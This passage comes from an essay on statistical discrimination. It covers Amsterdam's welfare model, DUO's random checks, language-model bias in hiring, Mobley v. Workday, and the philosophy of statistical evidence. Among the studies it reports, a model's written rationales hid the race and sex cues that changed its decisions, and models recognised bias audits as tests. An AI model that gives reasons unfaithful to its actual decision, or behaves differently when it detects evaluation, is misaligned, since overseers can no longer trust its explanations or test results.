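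All these figures depend on the caseworkers' labels. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly labelled 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, and the true base rate was 47 per cent in both groups. If the model flagged the mislabelled applications as often as others with the same label, the actual false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be about 48 per cent, not 33. The non-Dutch applicant would then have two grounds for complaint and the Dutch applicant none.

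### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the model by *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to the rest.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the training data contains 1,000 applicants from each group, and caseworkers labelled 600 of the non-Western applicants and 400 of the Western ones as worth investigating.

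| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, in order | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, in order | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so a feature that helped the model only by revealing nationality stops being useful. Features that carry other information about the application can still help. This method can set the weights before training starts, whereas group DRO keeps adjusting them in response to the model's errors. But it removes the difference between the groups' base rates whether that difference came from biased caseworkers or from the applications themselves.

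The city had tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators had rechecked the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers had been. After reweighting, it wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two nationality groups.

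As a side effect, the correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It did the same to the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the city had tried to correct only for nationality.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 the reweighted model screened every new application, and its flags now affected applicants. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's bias. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, but investigators were barely more likely than before to find a problem. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

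Reweighting may have overcorrected the model. If the groups' base rates were closer together in the summer of 2023 than in the training data, weights designed for the old gap would push too far in the other direction. But the first model was run on earlier applications and the reweighted model on new ones, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of reweighting from the effect of different applications. To isolate the effect of reweighting, the city would have to run both versions on the same new applications and investigate everyone either version flagged.

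A simpler explanation for the large number of investigations is that caseworkers had labelled more than half of the training examples as worth investigating, but normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. A model trained on such data gives scores that are far too high in ordinary use, where the base rate is much lower. If half of the training examples and 7 per cent of real applications are worth investigating, then by Bayes' rule an application that scores 0.56 has about a 9 per cent chance of being worth investigating. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to be 56 per cent sure. This calculation is rough because what caseworkers flagged may differ from what deserved investigation.

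A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias against Dutch applicants, which Lighthouse Reports considers harder to explain. It also would not have corrected the caseworkers' labels, which affected both the training and the tests. Because the model replaced the old process entirely during the pilot, the city could not check whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

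The pilot shows that fairness on old applications did not guarantee fairness on new ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved X-ray models between hospitals. The pilot is weaker evidence against reweighting as a method.

### Checking people at random

Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for checks by random sample, exempting a few vulnerable groups. All other students have the same chance of a visit, whatever their education or address. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination, recommended that the whole government stop profiling people with data and check either a random sample or everybody. It argued that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better.

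If a profile works, dropping it means that the same number of checks will find less misuse. Suppose 5 per cent of students misuse the grant, and a good profile can select a group in which 10 per cent do.

| | Visits | Misuse found | Needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Random, same number of visits | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Random, same misuse found | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |

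If a profile doubles the success rate, DUO would have to make 2,000 more visits to catch as many people at random, all of them to students who had done nothing wrong. This is the best argument for profiling, and the highest Dutch court for benefit cases accepted a version of it in 2015, when it allowed municipalities to use risk profiles for efficiency. But if the profile predicts nothing, random checks find just as much misuse with the same number of visits, and the needless visits no longer fall mainly on one group.

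Profiling can also be expensive when it goes wrong. DUO's two repayment schemes will cost about €141 million, including just over €47 million to reverse the penalties and roughly €54 million for administration. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that the commission sees a lower risk of such costs as one advantage of random checks.

An agency can also make random checks less burdensome. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) describes a pilot in which DUO asked randomly chosen students to send proof of their address, such as a rental contract. Many did, and an evaluation found that students appreciated this kind of check. DUO plans to make it a regular first step, so that inspectors visit only when the documents leave doubt.

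The ministry still wants a new risk model but says it lacks enough clean data to validate one. Past visits provide little information about students whom neither the old profile nor the staff selected. Random checks can supply the missing data because they measure how common misuse is in every group, including those nobody suspected. An agency that wants an accurate profile therefore needs some random checks anyway. Random selection does not guarantee fair treatment afterward, because inspectors can still judge the same evidence differently for different students.

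### Using data on origin to find bias

Testing whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or sex. An agency can therefore test a model for bias against women much more easily than against an ethnic minority.

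The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception where using such data is "strictly necessary for the purpose of ensuring bias detection and correction". The original exception covers developers of high-risk AI systems, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. Holstege and colleagues say it is still legally uncertain how the exception fits with the GDPR.

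Amnesty International notes that it is unclear whether a set of rules as simple as DUO's score counts as an "AI system" under the Act. If it does not, an agency with a crude scoring table would have less freedom to look for ethnic bias than one with a sophisticated model, although the table can do just as much harm.

The two Dutch audits avoided the problem by using totals instead of individual records. The statistics office rounded its figures on students' origins to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only the numbers of correct and incorrect flags in each group. Both methods protect privacy, but they limit what an auditor can check. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it repeated parts of the analysis.

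## Language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam's welfare model learned from caseworkers' judgements about which applications deserved investigation. Those labels were subjective, but they at least concerned the question the city wanted to answer. An employer who asks a general-purpose language model to choose between two applicants' résumés is relying on a system whose training included no measure of job performance. Its developers first trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then adjusted it, in a stage called *alignment*, to follow instructions and give answers that fit people's norms and preferences.

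It is therefore doubtful that such a model practises statistical discrimination, even if it treats applicants differently by group. The employer in Phelps's theory considers race or sex because it helps him predict ability, and better evidence about ability could prove him wrong. A language model gets better at predicting text by matching what people write about women or disabled people at work, whether they are reporting facts or repeating prejudices. Alignment training then rewards answers that raters approve of. The model's choices might still reflect real differences in performance if the writers or raters knew about them, but nothing in the training checks whether they did.

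An employer could get the missing label by training a model on how well its past recruits performed, but biased ratings would then be a problem, as they were for the help desk. The studies below tested general-purpose models without that extra training.

### Before and after alignment

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 language models choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 177 American occupations. They created 100 profiles for each occupation and wrote eight versions of each profile, one for each combination of man or woman, white or Black, and disabled or not. A block near the top of the résumé stated these traits outright. Each model judged 70,800 pairs. The applicants in each pair also differed in qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to education,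 experience and skills, and how much to group membership.

Nine of the models were trained only to predict text, and the other 20 also went through alignment. The table shows how often applicants from each group succeeded with the aligned models and with human employers, relative to otherwise identical applicants from outside the group.

| | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% more often | 4% more often |
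| Black applicants | 9% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled applicants | 6% less often | 41% less often |

An advantage of 13 per cent means that a woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Being a woman raised an applicant's chances with the aligned models about as much as an extra year of education. The human figures come from a review of 169 matched-application experiments, in which employers replied to applicants individually rather than choosing between two. One large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found that Black applicants received only about 9 per cent fewer replies, so the size of the difference between the models and human employers depends on which human study is used.

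Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with the pre-trained version of each to isolate the effect of alignment. The first two columns here are calculated from the changes they report.

| | Before alignment | After alignment | Growth of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often | 396% |
| Black applicants | 1.9% more often | 10.0% more often | 413% |
| Disabled applicants | 3.4% less often | 8.4% less often | 152% |

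The last column exaggerates how much alignment changed the models' priorities. Before alignment, nothing in the résumés, including qualifications, had much effect on the models' choices. Alignment raised the weights on qualifications too, by 235 to 352 per cent. Relative to those weights, the advantage of being a woman grew by 10 to 48 per cent, while the penalty for disability shrank by a quarter or more. Even so, disabled applicants lose out to equally qualified applicants more often after alignment than before it.

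The aligned models' behaviour resembles Phelps's formula in form. They gave women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more credit for the same skills, but marked all three groups down when a résumé had no work experience, which also hid the applicant's skills. An employer with a low opinion of a group's average would also mark its members down when he had little other information. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. Their experiment could not have shown this, because they assigned qualifications at random without regard to group, and the applicants were fictional, so there was no job performance to check the inferences against.

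The researchers also looked into why disabled applicants fared worst. They examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose developer has published all of it. In the safety part of its alignment data, 4.6 per cent of the examples mention disability, 5.8 per cent gender and 5.1 per cent race. Examples that argue for a group's equality are 34 per cent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent rarer than for race.

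The researchers then changed one fact about an applicant, such as whether he was disabled, and measured how far this pushed the model's internal activity towards choosing him. In the last layer of the larger Olmo 3 model, alignment had raised the effect of being a woman by 0.27 and of being Black by 0.44, but lowered the effect of being disabled by 0.08. Two other models showed the same disadvantage for disability when results were averaged across layers. This fits the explanation based on training data, but activity in the last layer is so close to the final choice that it is hardly separate evidence. The researchers did not run a direct test, which would be to align the same model again with more examples about disability.

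### Higher scores and lower salaries

The advantage for women can disappear when models estimate pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Differences by race were less consistent.

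These versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those ways. The researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four of the models. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Much of the gap therefore came from wording that stood in for gender, which a woman could avoid by describing herself differently.

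The same model can be biased both for and against women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that models from the GPT-4 era were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. But most of the models offered women lower pay, although the gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries combined.

One possible explanation is that the salary question calls for a prediction, while "Whom should we hire?" sounds more like a question about fairness, which alignment addresses directly. Text on the internet contains a lot of information about pay, and women earn less on average, so a model could lower its estimate for a woman because it is predicting the market correctly. If this is right, the salary estimates are closer to true statistical discrimination than the hiring choices are. But the model would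 be predicting what employers pay women, not what women's work is worth, and an employer who set salaries this way would help preserve the pay gap.

The wording of a job advert also affects how models score applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six models that anyone can download and run. Adverts full of words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and "collaborative" language partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. But the results come from the same kind of explicit demographic information that favoured women and Black applicants in Wang and colleagues' study.

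### Résumés without names

Employers can delete names from résumés before a model screens them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how well this hides ethnicity and sex in Singapore, where most people are Chinese and there are large Malay and Indian minorities. They wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job adverts, then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and sex. A Malay candidate's résumé might list the Malay language and volunteering at a mosque, and a male candidate's might list building computers.

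All 18 models tested could identify the groups. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for sex. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers removed the details step by step for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to see which ones mattered.

| Details on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
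| Languages only | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An applicant's languages alone revealed ethnicity, while sex became clearer as several weak clues added up. Even if the languages were deleted, activities such as playing in a Malay percussion ensemble would probably still reveal ethnicity.

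The models then scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a candidate with the top score for a job. Since all the versions had the same qualifications, every group should have had one for every job. On average, a group had one for only about 30 per cent of jobs. Chinese men did best overall and Malay women worst. When the models instead compared each version with the neutral résumé, Chinese men again did best, but Indian candidates did worst.

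The order of the groups was fairly consistent across models, but the gap between the best and worst groups averaged only 6.3 percentage points. Most of the departure from equal scores therefore did not come from differences between groups. Adding a hobby or a language could make any candidate lose the top score, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory. The résumés also contained deliberately strong stereotypes, so Tan and colleagues do not present the gap as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

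Some of the details may also be relevant to the job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and a Singaporean employer might value Mandarin even if the advert doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly across male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In a separate test where only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models. That result makes the robotics club an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a preference for Mandarin.

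In Tschantz's terms, the study shows that anonymised résumés have a great capacity to reveal ethnicity, and that the details that reveal it affect the scores. It does not show that the models infer a candidate's ethnicity and lower the score because of it. Whether or not they do, deleting names would not protect Malay applicants from lower scores.

### From dialect to other cues

Researchers had already found that an indirect cue could produce a harsher judgement than an explicit one. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans. According to Keita and colleagues, instructions to be fair concealed that bias without removing it.

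Hofmann later worked with Tonneau, Sehgal and others to compare dialect with other signs of race. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), they sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They indicated the user's race by a name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or dialect, and measured how each cue changed the answers. For a given cue, the changes for Black and white users were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between different cues for the *same* group was only 0.66, and the effects of dialect were the least similar to those of the other cues.

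Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit statements of race often produced one, sometimes in opposite directions. The models may therefore be responding partly to the dialect itself, not just using it to infer race. Either way, an applicant who writes in African American English could lose out, and a test that changes only the names would miss it.

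### What the audit adds to the result

Even with a single cue, the way researchers ask the question can matter as much as the applicant's group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical attention. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which rated applications singly, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 demographic comparisons they had planned was statistically significant after they corrected for making so many. (Without a correction, one or two of the 36 would usually look significant by chance.)

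Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same measure. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so it is safest to treat them as similar in size. Wang and colleagues accounted for list position by randomising the order of each pair and controlling for it in their analysis.

In the simplest audit, the four applications were identical apart from the names. The models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked the applications equal every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show whether the models were hiding a racial preference. To get a usable result, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix stronger and weaker applications, which made the test harder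 to recognise.

Their results do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, although the headlines make the two harder to reconcile. In single ratings, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from zero to 0.07. Wang and colleagues also found an advantage for Black applicants of about 0.04 on this scale. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different cues and tasks.

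A large penalty for Black names is much harder to reconcile with the data. The models accepted 56 per cent of job applications, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. A penalty as large as the average among human employers would have produced a gap of about 18 points, and even one as large as the Fortune 500 figure would have produced a gap of about 5. Tan and colleagues' finding that language reveals ethnicity also holds, because it does not depend on how anyone asks the hiring question. The comparison of models before and after alignment is fairly reliable too, since both versions of a model faced the same task, although alignment may have taught the later version to recognise a fairness test. The evidence does not support a general statement that language models favour or penalise a particular group unless it specifies the cue, the task and the model.

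### Four attempts to constrain the models

The easiest constraint to apply is an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions and a method that changes the model's internal activity. The table shows these results alongside those for anonymised résumés. The studies used different models and measures, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

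| Constraint | Measured effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Little bias in simple tests, but gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in realistic ones | Karvonen and Marks |
| Written rationales | Average gap between groups in top scores rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points | Tan and colleagues |
| Removing names | Ethnicity still recoverable, with F1 of at least 0.93 | Tan and colleagues |
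| Internal editing | Gaps usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 | Karvonen and Marks |

The instructions stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added ordinary details to the prompt, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The resulting gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as in Wang and colleagues' study, and stayed about as large after the researchers removed every reference to diversity from the company's description. Gerszberg and colleagues also found that an appeal to fairness did not consistently reduce bias.

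Asking for reasons was no more reliable. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, the gap vanished when the models had to reason before deciding, but it came back when they also had to be highly selective. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so a manager checking the explanations for discrimination would have found none. In Tan and colleagues' study, asking for rationales widened the gaps on average, but it narrowed them for some models, so the average increase may be due to chance.

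Internal editing works on the long lists of numbers, called activations, that a model computes as it reads. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about white candidates and for prompts about Black ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race. They then adjusted the activations at every word and in every layer:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers and u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure. If white candidates average 3 and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers made the same edit for sex.

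The researchers found the directions using invented scenarios that stated race and sex explicitly, but removing them also worked on real résumés that revealed race only through a college. Before the edit, the models favoured members of alumni groups at Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those at Georgetown and Emory. If the models had been responding only to the colleges' prestige, removing a race direction learned from the invented scenarios should have made little difference. This is evidence that the models used the race implied by the college. The Singapore study lacks such evidence of use, although the two studies concern different cues and groups.

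The edit lowered scores on a general-knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. It changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in tests where the models had not been biased. Neither figure shows whether the edited models chose worse employees. When insurers stopped using sex, they could calculate how much less accurate their prices became, but there is no record of job performance to compare with these models' choices. An employer who wanted to keep the proxy on the grounds that it improved hiring would have no evidence for that claim.

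Employers who rent a commercial model usually can't edit it internally, because they don't have access to its activations. Karvonen and Marks applied internal editing to only four open models and did not test it for age or disability. Removing one direction may also leave more complicated traces of race in the model, as it did in the chest X-ray networks.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether the maker of a screening tool can be liable for discrimination against thousands of applicants. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other people over forty joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court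 for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the tools rely on biased training data or reproduce employers' past discrimination. If they are right, the tools do have a label, but it records whom employers chose in the past rather than how well people did the job.

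In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw the critical issue as whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over forty. Private lawsuits of this kind have become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

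More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent applicants nationwide on grounds of race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and to break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

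That last comparison is weak evidence for Workday. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have turned them down, so they would report rejections whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful test would compare success rates by age among all applicants, at employers with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and Workday says this is because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. If those records include the year applicants left school, the expert could estimate their ages from it, as the help desk could. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

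## Whether group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence

The court will judge Workday's software by its effect on whole groups of applicants. But many people who object to a demographic proxy are complaining about how someone reasoned about *them*. The young woman in Hinsch's example objects, "Don't judge me by my group!" even though the employer has the averages right. Philosophers have mostly studied this complaint through trials, because courts often refuse to rely on the kind of statistics that employers and insurers use every day.

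### The gatecrasher

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for the entrance fee, with no evidence except those two numbers. A civil court normally finds for whichever side is more probably right, and the probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent. Yet it seems wrong to hold him liable. If he should lose on that figure, so should every other spectator, and the organisers could collect 1,000 fees although 499 people had already paid.

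Convicting someone on group statistics alone seems wrong even when they make guilt very likely. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, describe a stadium where only ten of 1,000 spectators bought tickets, so any one of them is 99 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher. They also compare two lawsuits over an accident caused by a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's testimony but usually reject the market share as evidence, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

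The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats such cases as a key challenge to the idea that a standard of proof is simply a level of probability. Some writers think the unease is a mistake. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a verdict. Those who disagree usually say that the case against the spectator lacks *individualized evidence*, meaning evidence tied to his own conduct or situation. But as Enoch and colleagues point out, this only renames the problem, because the crowd figure is also evidence about him. Those who disagree with Krauss still need to explain why a court should prefer one kind of evidence when both make guilt equally probable.

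### Evidence with a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposed that the missing ingredient is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs Smith to swerve into a parked car. She could not see its colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten taxis in town that night. Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would count as individualized:

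| Further evidence | Causal link to Red Cab's responsibility |
|---|---|
| A witness says the taxi looked red | The taxi's being red would explain what he saw |
| Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which became a drunken brawl | The party would explain why a Red Cab driver caused the accident |
| A red taxi with a drunk driver crashed four blocks further on | His drunkenness would explain both accidents |

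Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such link to the accident, because neither caused the other.

Thomson accepts that individualized evidence, such as a witness's testimony, may be less reliable than a good statistic. Her objection is that a jury relying on the statistic is right only by luck, if it is right. She imagines a jury that cannot agree and tosses a coin. Even if the defendant is guilty and deserves the penalty, the jurors impose it unjustly, because they were only lucky to be right. In another of her cases, Tice and another man independently fire at a third. One pellet kills him, and Tice fired 95 of the 100 pellets. A jury that convicts Tice of murder has good reason to think him guilty, but Thomson thinks that it, too, would be right only by luck. Causal evidence is different. If the witness saw red because the taxi was red, what he saw guarantees that the taxi was red.

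On this account, the help desk's test is better evidence than an applicant's age, because skill helps an applicant pass, whereas a lack of skill doesn't make anyone over fifty. But the account allows some demographic proxies, because it excludes mere correlates rather than group traits, and a group trait can be a cause. If being young and male makes some people drive recklessly, sex may help to explain a crash, much as the party helps to explain Mrs Smith's accident. Thomson also accepts that statistics can be individualized evidence. If a company's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, the figures are some evidence that the company intends to discriminate, which would explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

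### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues offer a test that does not depend on causes. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. After the draw, but before you see the result, you do not *know* that you have lost, however sure you are. Now suppose your ticket had better odds, but you have read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours are not among them. Newspapers make mistakes, so the chance that you have won might again be one in a million, but this time you do know that you have lost. The difference is that the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won, whereas the odds would have been the same.

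They call this property *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. A verdict against the spectator based on the crowd figure is insensitive, because if he had paid, the figure would have been the same and the court would still have ruled against him. The help desk's treatment of older applicants has the same fault. With a cutoff of 75 per cent, the test still makes a difference for younger applicants, but the help desk rejects every older applicant whatever her result, so it would have rejected her even if she had the skill.

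Having explained the unease, Enoch and colleagues deny that it should matter to the law for its own sake. They ask you to choose a criminal justice system for your children to live under. In one, the courts convict only on evidence that can support knowledge. In the other, the evidence is less respectable but the courts convict fewer innocent people. Choosing the first would be a fetish, they say, and members of the same team return to the charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

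Their own reason for distrusting the crowd figure is practical. A court that punishes people whatever they do gives them no reason to obey the law. In an invented example, a ticket costs $20 and the fine for gatecrashing is $100. If the court fines everyone because of the crowd figure, a spectator who buys a ticket pays $20 and still gets the fine. If the court relies on a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time, buying a ticket reduces his expected fine from $70 to $30, which saves him more than the ticket costs.

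The same thing happened to Coate and Loury's Blues, who trained less because training did less to change how employers treated them. So the incentive argument applies well beyond courts, but it counts against proxies only where people can do something about the target. Women in Los Angeles had to make larger pension contributions because women live longer on average. Charging them more did not weaken any useful incentive of that kind, since a woman could not choose a shorter life to qualify for a smaller contribution. Enoch and colleagues accept this limit, and they see no practical reason to take accurate statistics less seriously than other evidence where incentives don't matter.

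Sensitivity also can't replace probability. At a false positive rate of 0.18 per cent, SKYNET would almost certainly not have flagged a courier's phone if it had belonged to an ordinary person, so its correct flags were sensitive. But in the earlier example, 99.5 per cent of its flags were wrong. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, objects that a false verdict can never be sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false. Yet if several convincing witnesses are all mistaken, the court that believed them has arguably done nothing wrong. Other philosophers prefer *safety*, which requires that the court could not easily have been mistaken. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their original sensitivity test against this rival in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

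### Exceptions and the cost of a mistake

If 60 per cent of a rodeo crowd climbed the fence, a court may be justified in being 60 per cent confident that a certain spectator did. In her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Sarah Moss argues that the fault is that the court does not *know* he is 60 per cent likely to have done so, because it has not ruled out that he might be an exception to what is true of the crowd. She adds a moral rule that people should often keep this possibility in mind when they form opinions about someone.

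Moss's argument depends heavily on this rule. A witness who is usually reliable may also be making an exceptional mistake, and a court that had to rule out every such possibility could never convict anyone. She therefore needs a moral reason for taking possible exceptions seriously with statistics but ignoring them with witnesses. This fits racial profiling well, where people have often ignored exceptions with bad results. It is harder to see why a bus company deserves the same consideration.

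*Moral Encroachment* (Moss 2018) examines a more general idea, that the moral features of an opinion can affect whether someone is justified in holding it. A standard example comes from Gendler. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men at the club may well have been attendants, so the statistics might have seemed to support her assumption.

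Rima Basu thinks that a belief about someone based on group statistics can itself wrong that person, even if nobody acts on it. She argues in *Moral Encroachment And Doxastic Wronging* that evidence alone never settles what someone should believe, because what they want to know also matters. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, holds that accepting "Jones is a janitor" because most Salvadoreans at a school are janitors breaks a rule of rationality as well as a moral one. In Bolinger's view, the more harm a mistake would do, the better the evidence someone needs before dismissing the possibility of being wrong.

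The help desk's 75 per cent cutoff is already a rule like this, but the firm set it by counting only its own losses. If it also counted the harm to skilled applicants it mistakenly rejects, it would need better evidence to turn an applicant away, and might have to hire some people it is less than 75 per cent sure of.

Franklin's case supports this view less than it seems to. The club's attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so anyone who had combined the two facts by Bayes' rule would have concluded that he was almost certainly not an attendant. The woman ignored the better evidence, and we can criticise her for that without any special moral standard. The case would be a proper test if there were no uniforms, nine in ten Black men at the club were staff, and nothing else distinguished staff from guests. Bolinger could then say that 90 per cent is not enough, given how humiliating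 the mistake would be for the tenth man, but the word of a 90 per cent reliable witness that he was an attendant would not be enough either. High stakes require stronger evidence of every kind, and on their own they do not make group statistics worse than other evidence of the same strength. Bolinger also claims that inferences from demographic generalizations tend to expose members of the group disproportionately to the risks of mistakes, but this is a complaint about who suffers the errors rather than how someone reasons.

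Jessie Munton's *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) argues that an accurate generalization can still mislead someone about where it holds. This fault does not depend on the stakes. An employer may know that 40 per cent of Blues have trained and take this to be true of Blues in general, when it is true of Blues who face the present hiring standard. DUO made a similar mistake when it kept using distance to rank vocational students, although distance predicted nothing among them. Testing a generalization in new conditions can expose such errors. But an employer avoids the error by claiming only that 40 per cent of these applicants have trained, given the standards that firms now apply.

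### Being treated as an individual

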